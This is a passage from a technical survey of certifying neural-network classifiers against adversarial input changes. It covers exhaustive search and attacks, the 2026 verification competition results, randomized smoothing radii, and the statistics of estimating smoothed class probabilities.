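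Separate queries can run in parallel, and their partial results remain useful. If 40 of 42 queries end in proofs and the other two time out, the untargeted guarantee is undecided, but the 40 pairwise certificates are still valid.

Bounds that take little compute usually remove many rivals before any search starts. A program can also discard rivals by comparing them with each other. In the three-class network, f_2 − f_3 equals h_1, which is never negative. Class 3's score therefore cannot reach class 1's unless class 2's does too, and the program only has to run the search for class 2. The test that Tjeng and colleagues use would not detect this, because the interval bounds for f_2 and f_3, 0 to 3 and 0 to 1.5, overlap.

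A counterexample against any one rival class refutes the untargeted guarantee, but a proof must cover every rival. The order of the queries therefore matters only when the classifier is not robust. If there are 42 queries of one minute each and only one rival has a counterexample, finding it takes anywhere from 1 to 42 minutes. It makes sense to start with the rival that has the lowest margin bound, because the bound reflects both the current margin and how quickly an attacker might reduce it. If a query times out, the program should still try the remaining rivals, since any of them could yield a counterexample.

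### Attacking each class in turn

Programs usually attack the network before starting a long search, because a successful attack makes the search unnecessary. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that each increase some measure of error, and returns to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. In untargeted attacks this measure is often the highest rival score minus f_y, so each step raises the score of the current highest rival relative to f_y.

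Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed that an attack that raises the leading rival's score can fail even on a linear classifier. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, with f_y = 1 and rival scores f_A = 0.9x and f_B = −1.2x. Only B can exceed f_y, and only near x = −1. But A is the leading rival at any positive x, so an attack that starts there moves to x = 1, where A reaches only 0.9. An attack from a random starting point therefore fails half the time, and two such attacks have a 75% chance of at least one success. Running one attack towards A and one towards B always succeeds, because the attack towards B reaches x = −1.

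The MultiTargeted attack runs once for each rival class t, increasing f_t − f_y each time. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two untargeted runs succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an attack was possible, and in 92.39% of those where only one rival could overtake the correct class. MultiTargeted succeeded in every case where an attack was possible. For linear classifiers with K classes, K − 1 targeted runs provably always find the worst input, because each difference f_t − f_y is linear and an attack cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

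No such proof exists for deep networks, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues constructed examples in which the untargeted attack does better. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% at ε = 8/255, the lowest figure on the network's public leaderboard at the time. It reduced the accuracy of the corresponding MNIST network to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned untargeted attack reduced it to 88.21%.

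With many classes, attacking every rival separately takes too long, so one option is to attack only the few rivals with the highest scores. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four attacks, two of which each target nine classes. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100. The other two attacks add chances of success, since attacks with similar overall success rates can succeed on different inputs. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

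### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one.

One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, consists of such translations. Each task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a random logical formula, where a clause might be "p or q or not r". The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For this clause, a ReLU can compute max(0, r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLUs per variable can compute max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive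 in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero therefore has no fractional values and solves the formula. A program that verified every network quickly would thus solve every such formula quickly.

So unless P = NP, every complete method takes more than polynomial time on some networks. The result does not identify which networks are hard in practice. Four programs in the competition solved all 100 of these tasks, some with up to 100 variables, within a limit of about 100 seconds per task. Bunel and colleagues observed that difficulty depends on both ε and network size. The hardest cases are likely at intermediate ε, because a small ε leaves few units undecided and a large ε makes counterexamples easy to find.

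Comparing y with just one rival class is already NP-complete, so the difficulty does not come from the number of classes. Splitting an untargeted question into separate queries multiplies the work by at most K − 1. The NP-completeness theorem does not limit incomplete methods.

### Search order and tighter bounds

Plain branch and bound processes subproblems in the order in which it creates them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, a program that starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. ABONN ranks a subproblem higher if its bound is more negative and if it comes from more splits, since a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm. It sometimes explores lower-ranked subproblems too, in case the ranking is wrong. The table gives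 the number of problems each program solved within 1,000 seconds.

| Dataset | Problems | Plain search | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |

ABONN solved more than twice as many CIFAR-10 problems as either alternative but slightly fewer MNIST problems than plain search. The comparison may understate the performance of α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound, because that tool is designed for graphics processors and the paper lists only an eight-core machine.

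Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested a similar ranking on 690 problems, with a version that explores more randomly at first. They report best-case speedups of 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. The method helped most on problems that ended in a counterexample, as expected, because a proof has to cover every subproblem whatever the order. On one CIFAR-10 network, however, Fukuda and colleagues found that proofs also became faster, perhaps because the new order led to better choices of units to split.

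Tighter bounds help with proofs more directly, because they reduce the number of splits. Shmuel and Katz increased the number of problems Marabou solved from 202 to 301 out of 344, a 49% gain, by constraining a few groups of units. With constraints on nearly all groups, Marabou solved only 94, because computing the constraints used up too much of the time limit of just under four hours. On one of the six networks, however, constraining nearly all groups worked best, with all 36 problems solved, compared with 29 when only a few groups were constrained. Each problem was to determine whether the network's outputs stay within a fixed distance of their original values, so the counts don't apply directly to guarantees about the predicted class.

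### Results of the 2026 competition

Thirteen programs took part in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. On the 3,373 problems in the main track, α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 proofs and 1,182 valid counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems unsolved. Six sets of image-classification problems account for 199 of those 208:

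| Problems | Classes | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 10 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small fully connected networks | 10 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| German road signs | 43 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks trained for certification | 10 or 200 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

These success rates are not typical, because the benchmark organisers had filtered the CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and transformer sets to remove inputs that basic bound propagation could certify. They had also removed transformer inputs for which an attack succeeded. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set. This result needs independent confirmation, because the scoring rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

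SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation with no splitting, shows how much exhaustive search contributes. It found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and on the networks trained for certification, and 35 to α,β-CROWN's 38 on Tiny-ImageNet, but it produced no proofs on any of these three sets. Over the whole track, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 27% as many proofs.

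Simple attacks miss some counterexamples, though. Another benchmark includes problems whose counterexamples its designers hid from standard attacks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45, although α,β-CROWN's developers designed the benchmark.

The "unsolved" column combines timeouts with crashes and other failures. Ladner and colleagues report timeouts separately for a larger run, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on the six networks trained for certification. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 60.3% and 14.3% of the test images timed out, compared with 66.0% and 6.6% for a narrower network. If every image that timed out were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one, so even 1,000 seconds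 per image was not enough to establish which network is more robust.

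## Certifying by adding random noise to the input

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs on noisy inputs. Lipschitz bounds, bound propagation and exhaustive search all depend on the network's weights, and they tend to become loose or slow as networks grow.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier can be any program that returns one of K classes for every input. The noise η consists of d independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns class k for x + η. The smoothed classifier returns the class k with the highest p_k(x). The untargeted, pairwise and targeted guarantees keep their definitions, with p_k replacing the score f_k.

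In practice a program has to estimate these probabilities, but the formulas below treat them as known.

Smoothing can change the prediction even on an unperturbed input. Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier returns class 1 only between −0.25 and 0.25. With σ = 0.5, the probability of class 1 at x = 0 is 0.383. If class 2 covers both sides, its probability there is 0.617, and the smoothed classifier never returns class 1 at any input. If class 2 covers one side and class 3 the other, each has a probability of only 0.309, and the smoothed classifier still returns class 1 at x = 0. Whether smoothing eliminates a class therefore depends on how the other classes divide the rest of the input space.

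### How far a shift can move one probability

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of ℓ2 length ε. The noisy copies of x and those of x + δ form two overlapping clouds of the same shape. The clouds differ only along the direction of δ. Let s be a point's position in that direction, measured from x. In the first cloud s has mean 0, in the second it has mean ε, and in both its standard deviation is σ. The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

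exp((2εs − ε²) / (2σ²))

This ratio depends only on s and grows with it.

Now suppose the base classifier returns the predicted class y on a share p_A of the first cloud. The worst case for y is a region that holds p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second, so it should consist of the points with the lowest ratio. If a region leaves out some low-ratio points and includes higher-ratio ones, swapping equal shares of the first cloud between them keeps p_A the same and lowers the share of the second. The worst region is therefore the half-space of all points with s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The same half-space holds this share of the second cloud:

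Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ε/σ)

The probability of y at x + δ cannot be lower than this. For a rival t with probability p_t at x, the worst region lies at the other end, where the ratio is highest, and the probability of t cannot rise above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ε/σ)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived their guarantee this way in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To identify the half-space, they applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

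Neither bound contains d, the number of input values. On a full-size ImageNet image, which has 150,528 input values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, far more than any change the method certifies. But the bounds depend on the size of ε relative to the noise's spread along the one direction the attacker chooses, and that spread is only 0.5.

### Three radii from the same probabilities

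Class y stays ahead of t as long as the lower bound for y exceeds the upper bound for t. Since Φ is increasing, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ε/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ε/σ, which gives the pairwise radius

ε < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

The factor σ/2 is the same for every other class, so the pairwise radius is always smallest for the runner-up. The untargeted radius is therefore (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's probability.

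This is also a Lipschitz certificate. If the score of class k is defined as σΦ⁻¹(p_k), each score has Lipschitz constant 1 for any base classifier, so the radius is half the margin. Smoothing gets this property from the noise, without the restrictions on every layer that the networks with constant 1 described earlier require.

The one-versus-rest radius comes from merging all the rivals into a single class with probability 1 − p_A. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), the pairwise formula becomes

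ε < σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Within this radius, the probability of y stays above one half, which is sufficient for y to be the top class but not necessary when there are three or more classes. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that the threshold of one half gives the best possible radius only for two classes. The one-versus-rest radius cannot exceed the untargeted radius, because p_B is at most 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.15, the one-versus-rest radius is 0.421 and the untargeted radius is 0.470.

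The gap matters most when p_A is low. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that one-versus-rest certifies nothing once p_A is one half or less, and that the runner-up formula helps most at large σ, where the noise spreads the probability over more classes. One-versus-rest remains common because it requires estimating only one probability.

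### Why the probabilities alone cannot prove more

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities at x alone. The proof builds a base classifier that fails just beyond this radius. The classifier assigns y the half-space at the near end and the runner-up the half-space at the far end, which do not overlap because p_A + p_B is at most 1. The other classes divide the strip between the half-spaces so that each has its correct probability. This classifier has the required probabilities at x, but for any ε above the untargeted radius, the runner-up has a higher probability than y at x + δ. A method that certified a larger radius from the same probabilities would therefore give a false guarantee for this classifier. Two earlier guarantees for Gaussian smoothing had given smaller radii.

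The same construction works with any rival class t in place of the runner-up, so each pairwise radius is also the largest that a pairwise certificate can guarantee.

A particular network may be more robust than this worst case, but a two-class linear classifier is not. Smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and Cohen and colleagues show that the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for every σ. For other base classifiers, knowing more about them can justify a larger radius. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, study point-cloud classifiers whose predictions do not change when all the points move together. Smoothing preserves this property, so their certificate allows any shift of the whole cloud and limits only the rest of the attack. Delattre and colleagues instead use a Lipschitz constant of the base classifier to enlarge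 the radius.

### An example with five classes

In an example with σ = 0.5, the base classifier returns five classes with probabilities 0.45, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.01 on noisy copies of the input. The corresponding values of Φ⁻¹ are −0.126, −0.842, −0.915, −0.994 and −2.326. The smoothed classifier returns the first class, although the base classifier returns it for less than half of the noisy copies.

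The one-versus-rest formula gives 0.5 × (−0.126), which is negative, so it certifies nothing. The runner-up formula gives the untargeted radius, 0.25 × (−0.126 + 0.842) = 0.179. For the last class, the pairwise radius is 0.25 × (−0.126 + 2.326) = 0.550, about three times as large.

At a distance of 0.179, the worst-case classifier gives the first two classes a probability of 0.314 each. At a distance of 0.550, the worst-case classifier for the last class gives the first and last classes 0.110 each. The other three classes share the remaining 0.780, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.26 or more, well above the last class's 0.110.

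### A class below 1/K cannot win

The K probabilities add up to 1 at every input, so the highest is always at least 1/K. If the probability of t is below 1/K, some other class must have a higher one, and the smoothed classifier does not return t. The upper bound on the probability of t stays below 1/K as long as

ε < σ(Φ⁻¹(1/K) − Φ⁻¹(p_t))

In the example, 1/K is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.5 × (−0.842 + 2.326) = 0.742 for the last class. Between 0.550 and 0.742, the first class may become less probable than the last, so these probabilities cannot give a pairwise certificate, but the targeted guarantee still holds.

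| Class | Probability | Pairwise radius | Radius from the 1/K rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.179 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.197 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.217 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.550 | 0.742 |

Both columns are valid for the targeted guarantee, so a user can take the larger number in each row. The 1/K rule has the factor σ instead of σ/2 because it compares the probability of t with a fixed threshold, while the pairwise formula also has to allow for the probability of y falling as that of t rises. But the rule's threshold is lower than p_A, and with these values of p_A and K, it gives the larger radius only for classes with a probability below about 0.06. The rule does not use p_A, so it applies even when it is unclear which class has the highest probability.

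The radius of 0.742 is the best possible for the last class, because at that distance a base classifier can give all five classes a probability of 0.2, which is a tie. Xin and colleagues correctly state that no input within the pairwise radius is misclassified as t, but in this example the targeted guarantee can extend a third further.

With many classes, 1/K is too low a threshold to be much use. If K were 1,000 and p_A still 0.45, the rule would beat the pairwise radius only for classes with a probability below one in a billion. Comparing t with a smaller group of classes avoids this. Take m classes other than t, with a total probability of p_S at x. After the shift their total is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S) − ε/σ), and at least one of them has 1/m of it or more. So t cannot win while

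Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S) − ε/σ) / m > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ε/σ)

A group containing only y gives the pairwise radius, and a group of all K − 1 other classes gives the 1/K rule. If the example had 995 more classes, all with probability zero, the 1/K rule would give no guarantee about class 5, but the group of the first four classes would still give 0.742.

In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) use a similar average for a different guarantee, that a class stays among the k most probable. The class can drop out only if k other classes all reach its probability, so the average probability of any group of those k classes must reach it too. For k = 1, their certified radius is the one above. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and changes of up to 0.5, they certified the correct class as the most probable for 46.6% of images and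 as one of the top five for 62.8%.

### Other kinds of noise

The derivation used the normal distribution only to find where the density ratio is high or low. Lee and colleagues extend the argument to other noise distributions. They divide the space into regions where the ratio is constant and sort the regions by ratio. They then assign regions to y, starting with those whose probability falls by the largest factor under the shift, until y's total probability at x reaches p_A. The total probability of these regions at the shifted input is the lowest that y can have there. Assigning regions to a rival from the opposite end of the order gives the highest probability the rival can have.

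Uniform noise is the simplest case. It moves each input number by a random amount between −γ and γ, so each cloud is a box with constant density. Let v be the share of the first box that lies outside the second. In the worst case, y's probability falls by v and t's rises by v, so y stays ahead of t while v < (p_A − p_t)/2. If an attacker can change the input by at most ε in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), v is at most ε/(2γ). The pairwise radius is therefore γ(p_A − p_t), and the one-versus-rest radius, which Lee and colleagues give, is γ(2p_A − 1). In the five-class example, the untargeted radius is 0.25γ and the pairwise radius for the last class is 0.44γ. The 1/K rule gives only 0.38γ for that class, so which of these two rules gives the larger radius depends on the noise.

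This formula never gives a radius above γ, even when the base classifier always returns the same class. Uniform noise gives a much weaker guarantee against ℓ∞ attackers. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99, the one-versus-rest ℓ∞ radius is about 0.0004γ. Gaussian noise has a similar difficulty, because the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around such an image has a radius of only 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

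The best noise to add depends on which changes the attacker may make to the input. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, for inputs whose correct class has a probability just above one half, the best noise has density contours shaped like the Wulff crystal of the set of allowed changes. The proof does not cover inputs with a higher probability, but the paper reports that noise of this shape also works well in experiments. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee more abstractly, in terms of a distance between two noise distributions, so it covers both continuous and discrete noise.

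### Discrete data

Some inputs are lists of zeros and ones, such as a social network in which each entry records whether two people are connected. The attacker can flip a limited number of entries, and noise is added by flipping entries at random.

Suppose the noise flips each entry with probability 0.45 and the attacker flips one. A noisy copy of x has the original value at that position with probability 0.55, and a noisy copy of the altered input has it with probability 0.45. Any given noisy copy is therefore either 11/9 or 9/11 times as likely under the altered input as under x. With the five probabilities from before, the first class can fall from 0.45 to 0.368 at worst, and the runner-up can rise from 0.20 to 0.244, so the prediction is safe. If the attacker flips more entries, the program groups the noisy copies by how many of the altered positions have their original values. The worst-case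 probabilities are 0.323 and 0.299 after three flips, and 0.301 and 0.329 after four. The untargeted guarantee therefore covers up to three flips, while one-versus-rest again certifies nothing.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, show that r flips produce only r + 1 such groups, however long the input is. In an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, the number of groups grew with the square of the input length. On ImageNet images with 256 possible values per entry, both methods certified the same share of images, but computing the certificates from the probabilities took four days with the earlier method and 2.5 milliseconds with the newer one.

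Real networks of connections also need a different kind of noise, because nearly all their entries are zero. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of a citation dataset with 2,810 nodes and about six connections per node. Flipping each entry with probability 0.01 would add about 28 false connections per node, far more than the real ones. They therefore use a smaller probability for adding connections than for deleting them. In most of their experiments, comparing y with the runner-up certified more than one-versus-rest did, even after allowing for the extra uncertainty of estimating several probabilities.

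### What smoothing costs in accuracy

All these radii depend on a base classifier that recognizes noisy inputs. Networks trained only on clean images usually fail to recognize noisy ones, because in high dimensions the two look almost nothing alike. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with added noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training takes more computation and can reduce accuracy on clean images.

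Increasing σ lowers the p_A needed to certify a given radius but makes the image harder to recognize. With the one-versus-rest formula, certifying a radius of 1 requires p_A to exceed 0.99997 at σ = 0.25, 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1. On ImageNet, the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Removing the noise before classifying reduces the loss of accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The two models together count as the base classifier, so the guarantee holds without retraining either one. The table shows accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent, using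 the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 / 49 | 82.8 / 71.1 |
| 1 | 57 / 37 | 77.1 / 54.3 |
| 2 | 57 / 19 | 60.0 / 29.5 |
| 3 | 44 / 12 | 60.0 / 13.1 |

Part of the improvement comes from a much larger classifier and extra training data. Without smoothing, that classifier gets 88.6% of the images right, so smoothing lowers its accuracy by about 6 percentage points at the smallest radius and 29 at the two largest. At radius 3, the denoiser no longer helps much. The best network trained specifically for smoothing in Carlini and colleagues' comparison certified 23.4% of images at that radius, although it classified only 49.8% of unaltered images correctly.

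Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave better accuracy. Each further step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps lowered accuracy on unaltered images, in tests with σ between 1 and 2. When the base classifier took a vote over five denoised versions instead of using one, certified accuracy rose but ordinary accuracy fell. The paper attributes the rise to voting, which it says increases the probability of the correct class on easy images.

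Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to ImageNet and certified 70.1% of the images at a radius of 0.14. 56.1% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, so one in five certified images was misclassified.

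## Estimating smoothed class probabilities from samples

A program estimates p_A and p_B, the smoothed probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. These estimates can be too high or too low by chance, so the program uses a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. The certificate can be false only if at least one of these bounds is wrong. Before sampling, the user sets α, the largest acceptable probability of such an error.

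### The standard procedure

Most papers follow the procedure of Cohen and colleagues:

1. Run the base classifier on a pilot sample of 100 noisy copies, and let A be the class it returns most often.
2. Run it on a main sample of n = 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Turn this count into a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high (α = 0.001).
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the one-versus-rest radius. Otherwise abstain.

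The guarantee holds even if the pilot sample picks the wrong class. If A is not the most probable class, p_A is at most one half, so the lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. The main sample needs fresh copies because reusing the pilot sample would tend to overestimate the probability of a class that led it by luck.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If A appears x times, the bound is the value of p at which x or more appearances have probability α. For example, if A appears in 10 copies out of 10 and α = 0.001, the bound is the solution of p¹⁰ = 0.001, which is about 0.501. The bound is valid for any n because it uses the exact binomial distribution.

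If the base classifier returns A for every copy, the bound is α^(1/n), or 0.99993 for the standard settings. The certified radius is then 3.81σ, even if the classifier returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depends little on α. The main drawback is computing time, with 100,000 copies taking 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

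Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program compares the two highest counts and abstains if chance could explain the difference. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot make another class the most probable, but can bring two classes close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

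### Merging the rivals or bounding them separately

The one-versus-rest radius merges all rival classes, so the standard procedure needs only one bound, which can use all of α. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) traces this choice to Cohen and colleagues' pilot samples, in which mostly one or two classes appeared. If a single rival has nearly all the remaining probability, merging barely reduces the radius. But with pilot samples of 1,000 copies, Däubener and colleagues more often saw several classes.

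The runner-up radius needs separate bounds for A and its rivals. These bounds must all hold at once, so each gets a share of α, and a smaller share makes a bound looser. By the union bound, the chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of the shares, whether or not the failures are independent.

The table shows the resulting untargeted radii for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, assuming the counts match the true probabilities exactly. The last two columns use a separate bound for each class.

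| True probabilities | Rivals merged, one bound at α | Two bounds at α/2 | 5 classes, α/5 each | 1,000 classes, α/1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class 0.45, runner-up 0.20 | none | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.169 |
| Top class 0.80, runner-up 0.15 | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.458 |
| Top class 1 | 1.906 | 1.894 | 1.880 | 1.818 |

With known probabilities, the runner-up formula would give radii of 0.179 and 0.470 in the first two rows. For such inputs, keeping the rivals separate matters much more than how the program divides α. Merging the rivals gives the largest radius when the vote is unanimous.

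Bojchevski and colleagues explain why neither bounding p_A alone nor also bounding the runner-up class separately always gives the stronger certificate. They divide the allowed error probability α equally among the K classes, so each class gets α/K. This loosens the lower bound on p_A, which sometimes weakens the certificate more than the separate bound on the runner-up strengthens it.

In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) replaced the merged bound with two separate ones on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, which raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 with the same total α of 0.001. How α was split between the two bounds made no significant difference. The gain comes from inputs with a small p_A.

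### How many ways to divide α

Voráček computes a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound from the highest count among the rival classes. The class with that count may not be the true runner-up. Delattre and colleagues call splitting α between these two bounds invalid and say that each class needs α/K, which is one in a million for ImageNet (K = 1,000) when α = 0.001.

To justify the two-way split, suppose the pilot sample has fixed A, and let B be the rival class with the highest true probability. B is unknown, but it is a fixed class that does not depend on the main sample.

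1. An upper bound computed from B's own count, at α/2, falls below p_B with a chance of at most α/2.
2. The highest rival count is at least as high as B's count.
3. With the same n and the same share of α, a higher count gives a higher upper bound.
4. The bound from the highest rival count can therefore fall below p_B only if the bound from B's own count does, so this too has a chance of at most α/2.

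The lower bound on p_A adds another α/2 to the failure probability, for a total of α. This holds for any number of classes, even if the pilot sample picked the wrong class as A.

Delattre and colleagues object that the split "breaks the Bonferroni correction by assuming dependence between variables". But the union bound holds under any dependence, and the four steps assume none. Their appendix, whose stated concern is "simultaneous inferences about multiple parameters", describes a counterexample in words and leaves the numbers to a linked program. The program computes the probability of an event under a multinomial distribution, which is the distribution of the class counts. According to the description, this probability can fall below 1 − α without the correction. The uncorrected version uses α for every interval, whereas Voráček uses α/2.

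The point is correct if the event is that all K intervals contain their true probabilities. With 1,000 intervals that each miss with probability 0.0005, the union bound allows at least one miss in up to half of all samples. But an untargeted certificate does not need every interval to be right. A minor rival's interval can miss without making the radius too large, provided the bound from the highest rival count is still at least p_B. As described, the counterexample refutes a stronger claim than the one Voráček needs.

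The two-way split depends on how the program chooses A. In Delattre and colleagues' version with α/K, A is the class with the highest lower bound in the same sample that supplies the bounds. Because the program picks the highest of many bounds instead of fixing A in advance, the probability that A's lower bound is too high may be far above α/2. Dividing α by K covers every class the program might pick.

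Even then, α/2 might be enough. If 1,000 classes were equally probable, the class with the highest count would often get a lower bound above its true probability, but the next class would have almost the same count, so the program would certify nothing. Hung and Fithian's test, which Cohen and colleagues use in their prediction program, also compares the two highest counts in a single sample without dividing α by K. But it proves only which class is the most probable, so a radius would need a separate proof. Voráček's appendix assumes the top class is known. Anyone using the two-way split should therefore choose A from a separate pilot sample, as the standard procedure does.

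Delattre and colleagues divide α into fewer shares by grouping classes. After the pilot sample, they put the rival class with the highest count in one group and all the other rivals in a second. As long as the second group's total count is higher than the leading rival's, they move its most-counted class into a group of its own. The top class and each group then get equal shares of α, and the highest upper bound among the groups is the bound on p_B.

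If the pilot counts are 45, 20, 18, 16 and 1, the remaining rivals initially total 35. Moving out the class with 18 leaves 17, which is below 20, so the program stops with three groups and divides α by four. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it usually divided α by three to five. In tests with 10,000 copies, grouping did about as well as α/K when the votes were widely spread, about as well as merging when they were concentrated, and better than both in intermediate cases.

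The four-step argument also applies to these groups, because the pilot sample fixes them. Two bounds at α/2 would be enough, but grouping would then have no purpose, since a group's count is never lower than the highest count within it. With a separate pilot sample, the two-way split without groups always certifies a radius at least as large as the one certified with groups.

Däubener and colleagues also use two bounds at α/2, but they choose the rival from the pilot sample. They test whether one rival clearly leads the others, which happened for about 30% of inputs, and merge all rivals if none does. The gains in certified accuracy were minor. Unlike Voráček's method, theirs risks picking the wrong rival from the pilot sample, in which case the bound does not cover the true runner-up. The test limits the probability of this error to α, but the two bounds have already used another α, so the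 proven limit on the total error probability is at least 2α, not the α that the paper states. Liang's *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes bounding the two highest counts jointly, which would avoid splitting α.

### One named target

A pairwise certificate against one class t needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_t, each with error probability at most α/2. Because the user names t before sampling, the program does not search among rival classes, and α is divided the same way however many classes there are.

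In the five-class example, the last class has a probability of 0.01. If it appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 copies, the pairwise radius is 0.537, compared with 0.550 when the probabilities are known. The 1/K rule needs only the upper bound on p_t, at the full α, and gives a radius of 0.724 for the targeted guarantee. A user who wants the larger of the two radii can compute both from the bounds at α/2, which lowers the 1/K radius only to 0.723.

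The user must choose t before seeing the main sample, because picking the class with the lowest count afterwards would favour classes whose counts are low by chance. With several named targets, a single radius that covers them all needs only two bounds, because the four-step argument works for any fixed set of rivals. If each target has its own radius and all the radii must be correct at once, α must be divided among the targets.

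### A randomised bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound is usually more conservative than α requires because the count is a whole number, so the bound can take only n + 1 values. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, even a unanimous sample gives a bound of 0.933, so the bound is never wrong when the true probability is higher than that.

Voráček removes this slack by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. The new bound is the value of p at which

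P(count > x) + W · P(count = x) = α

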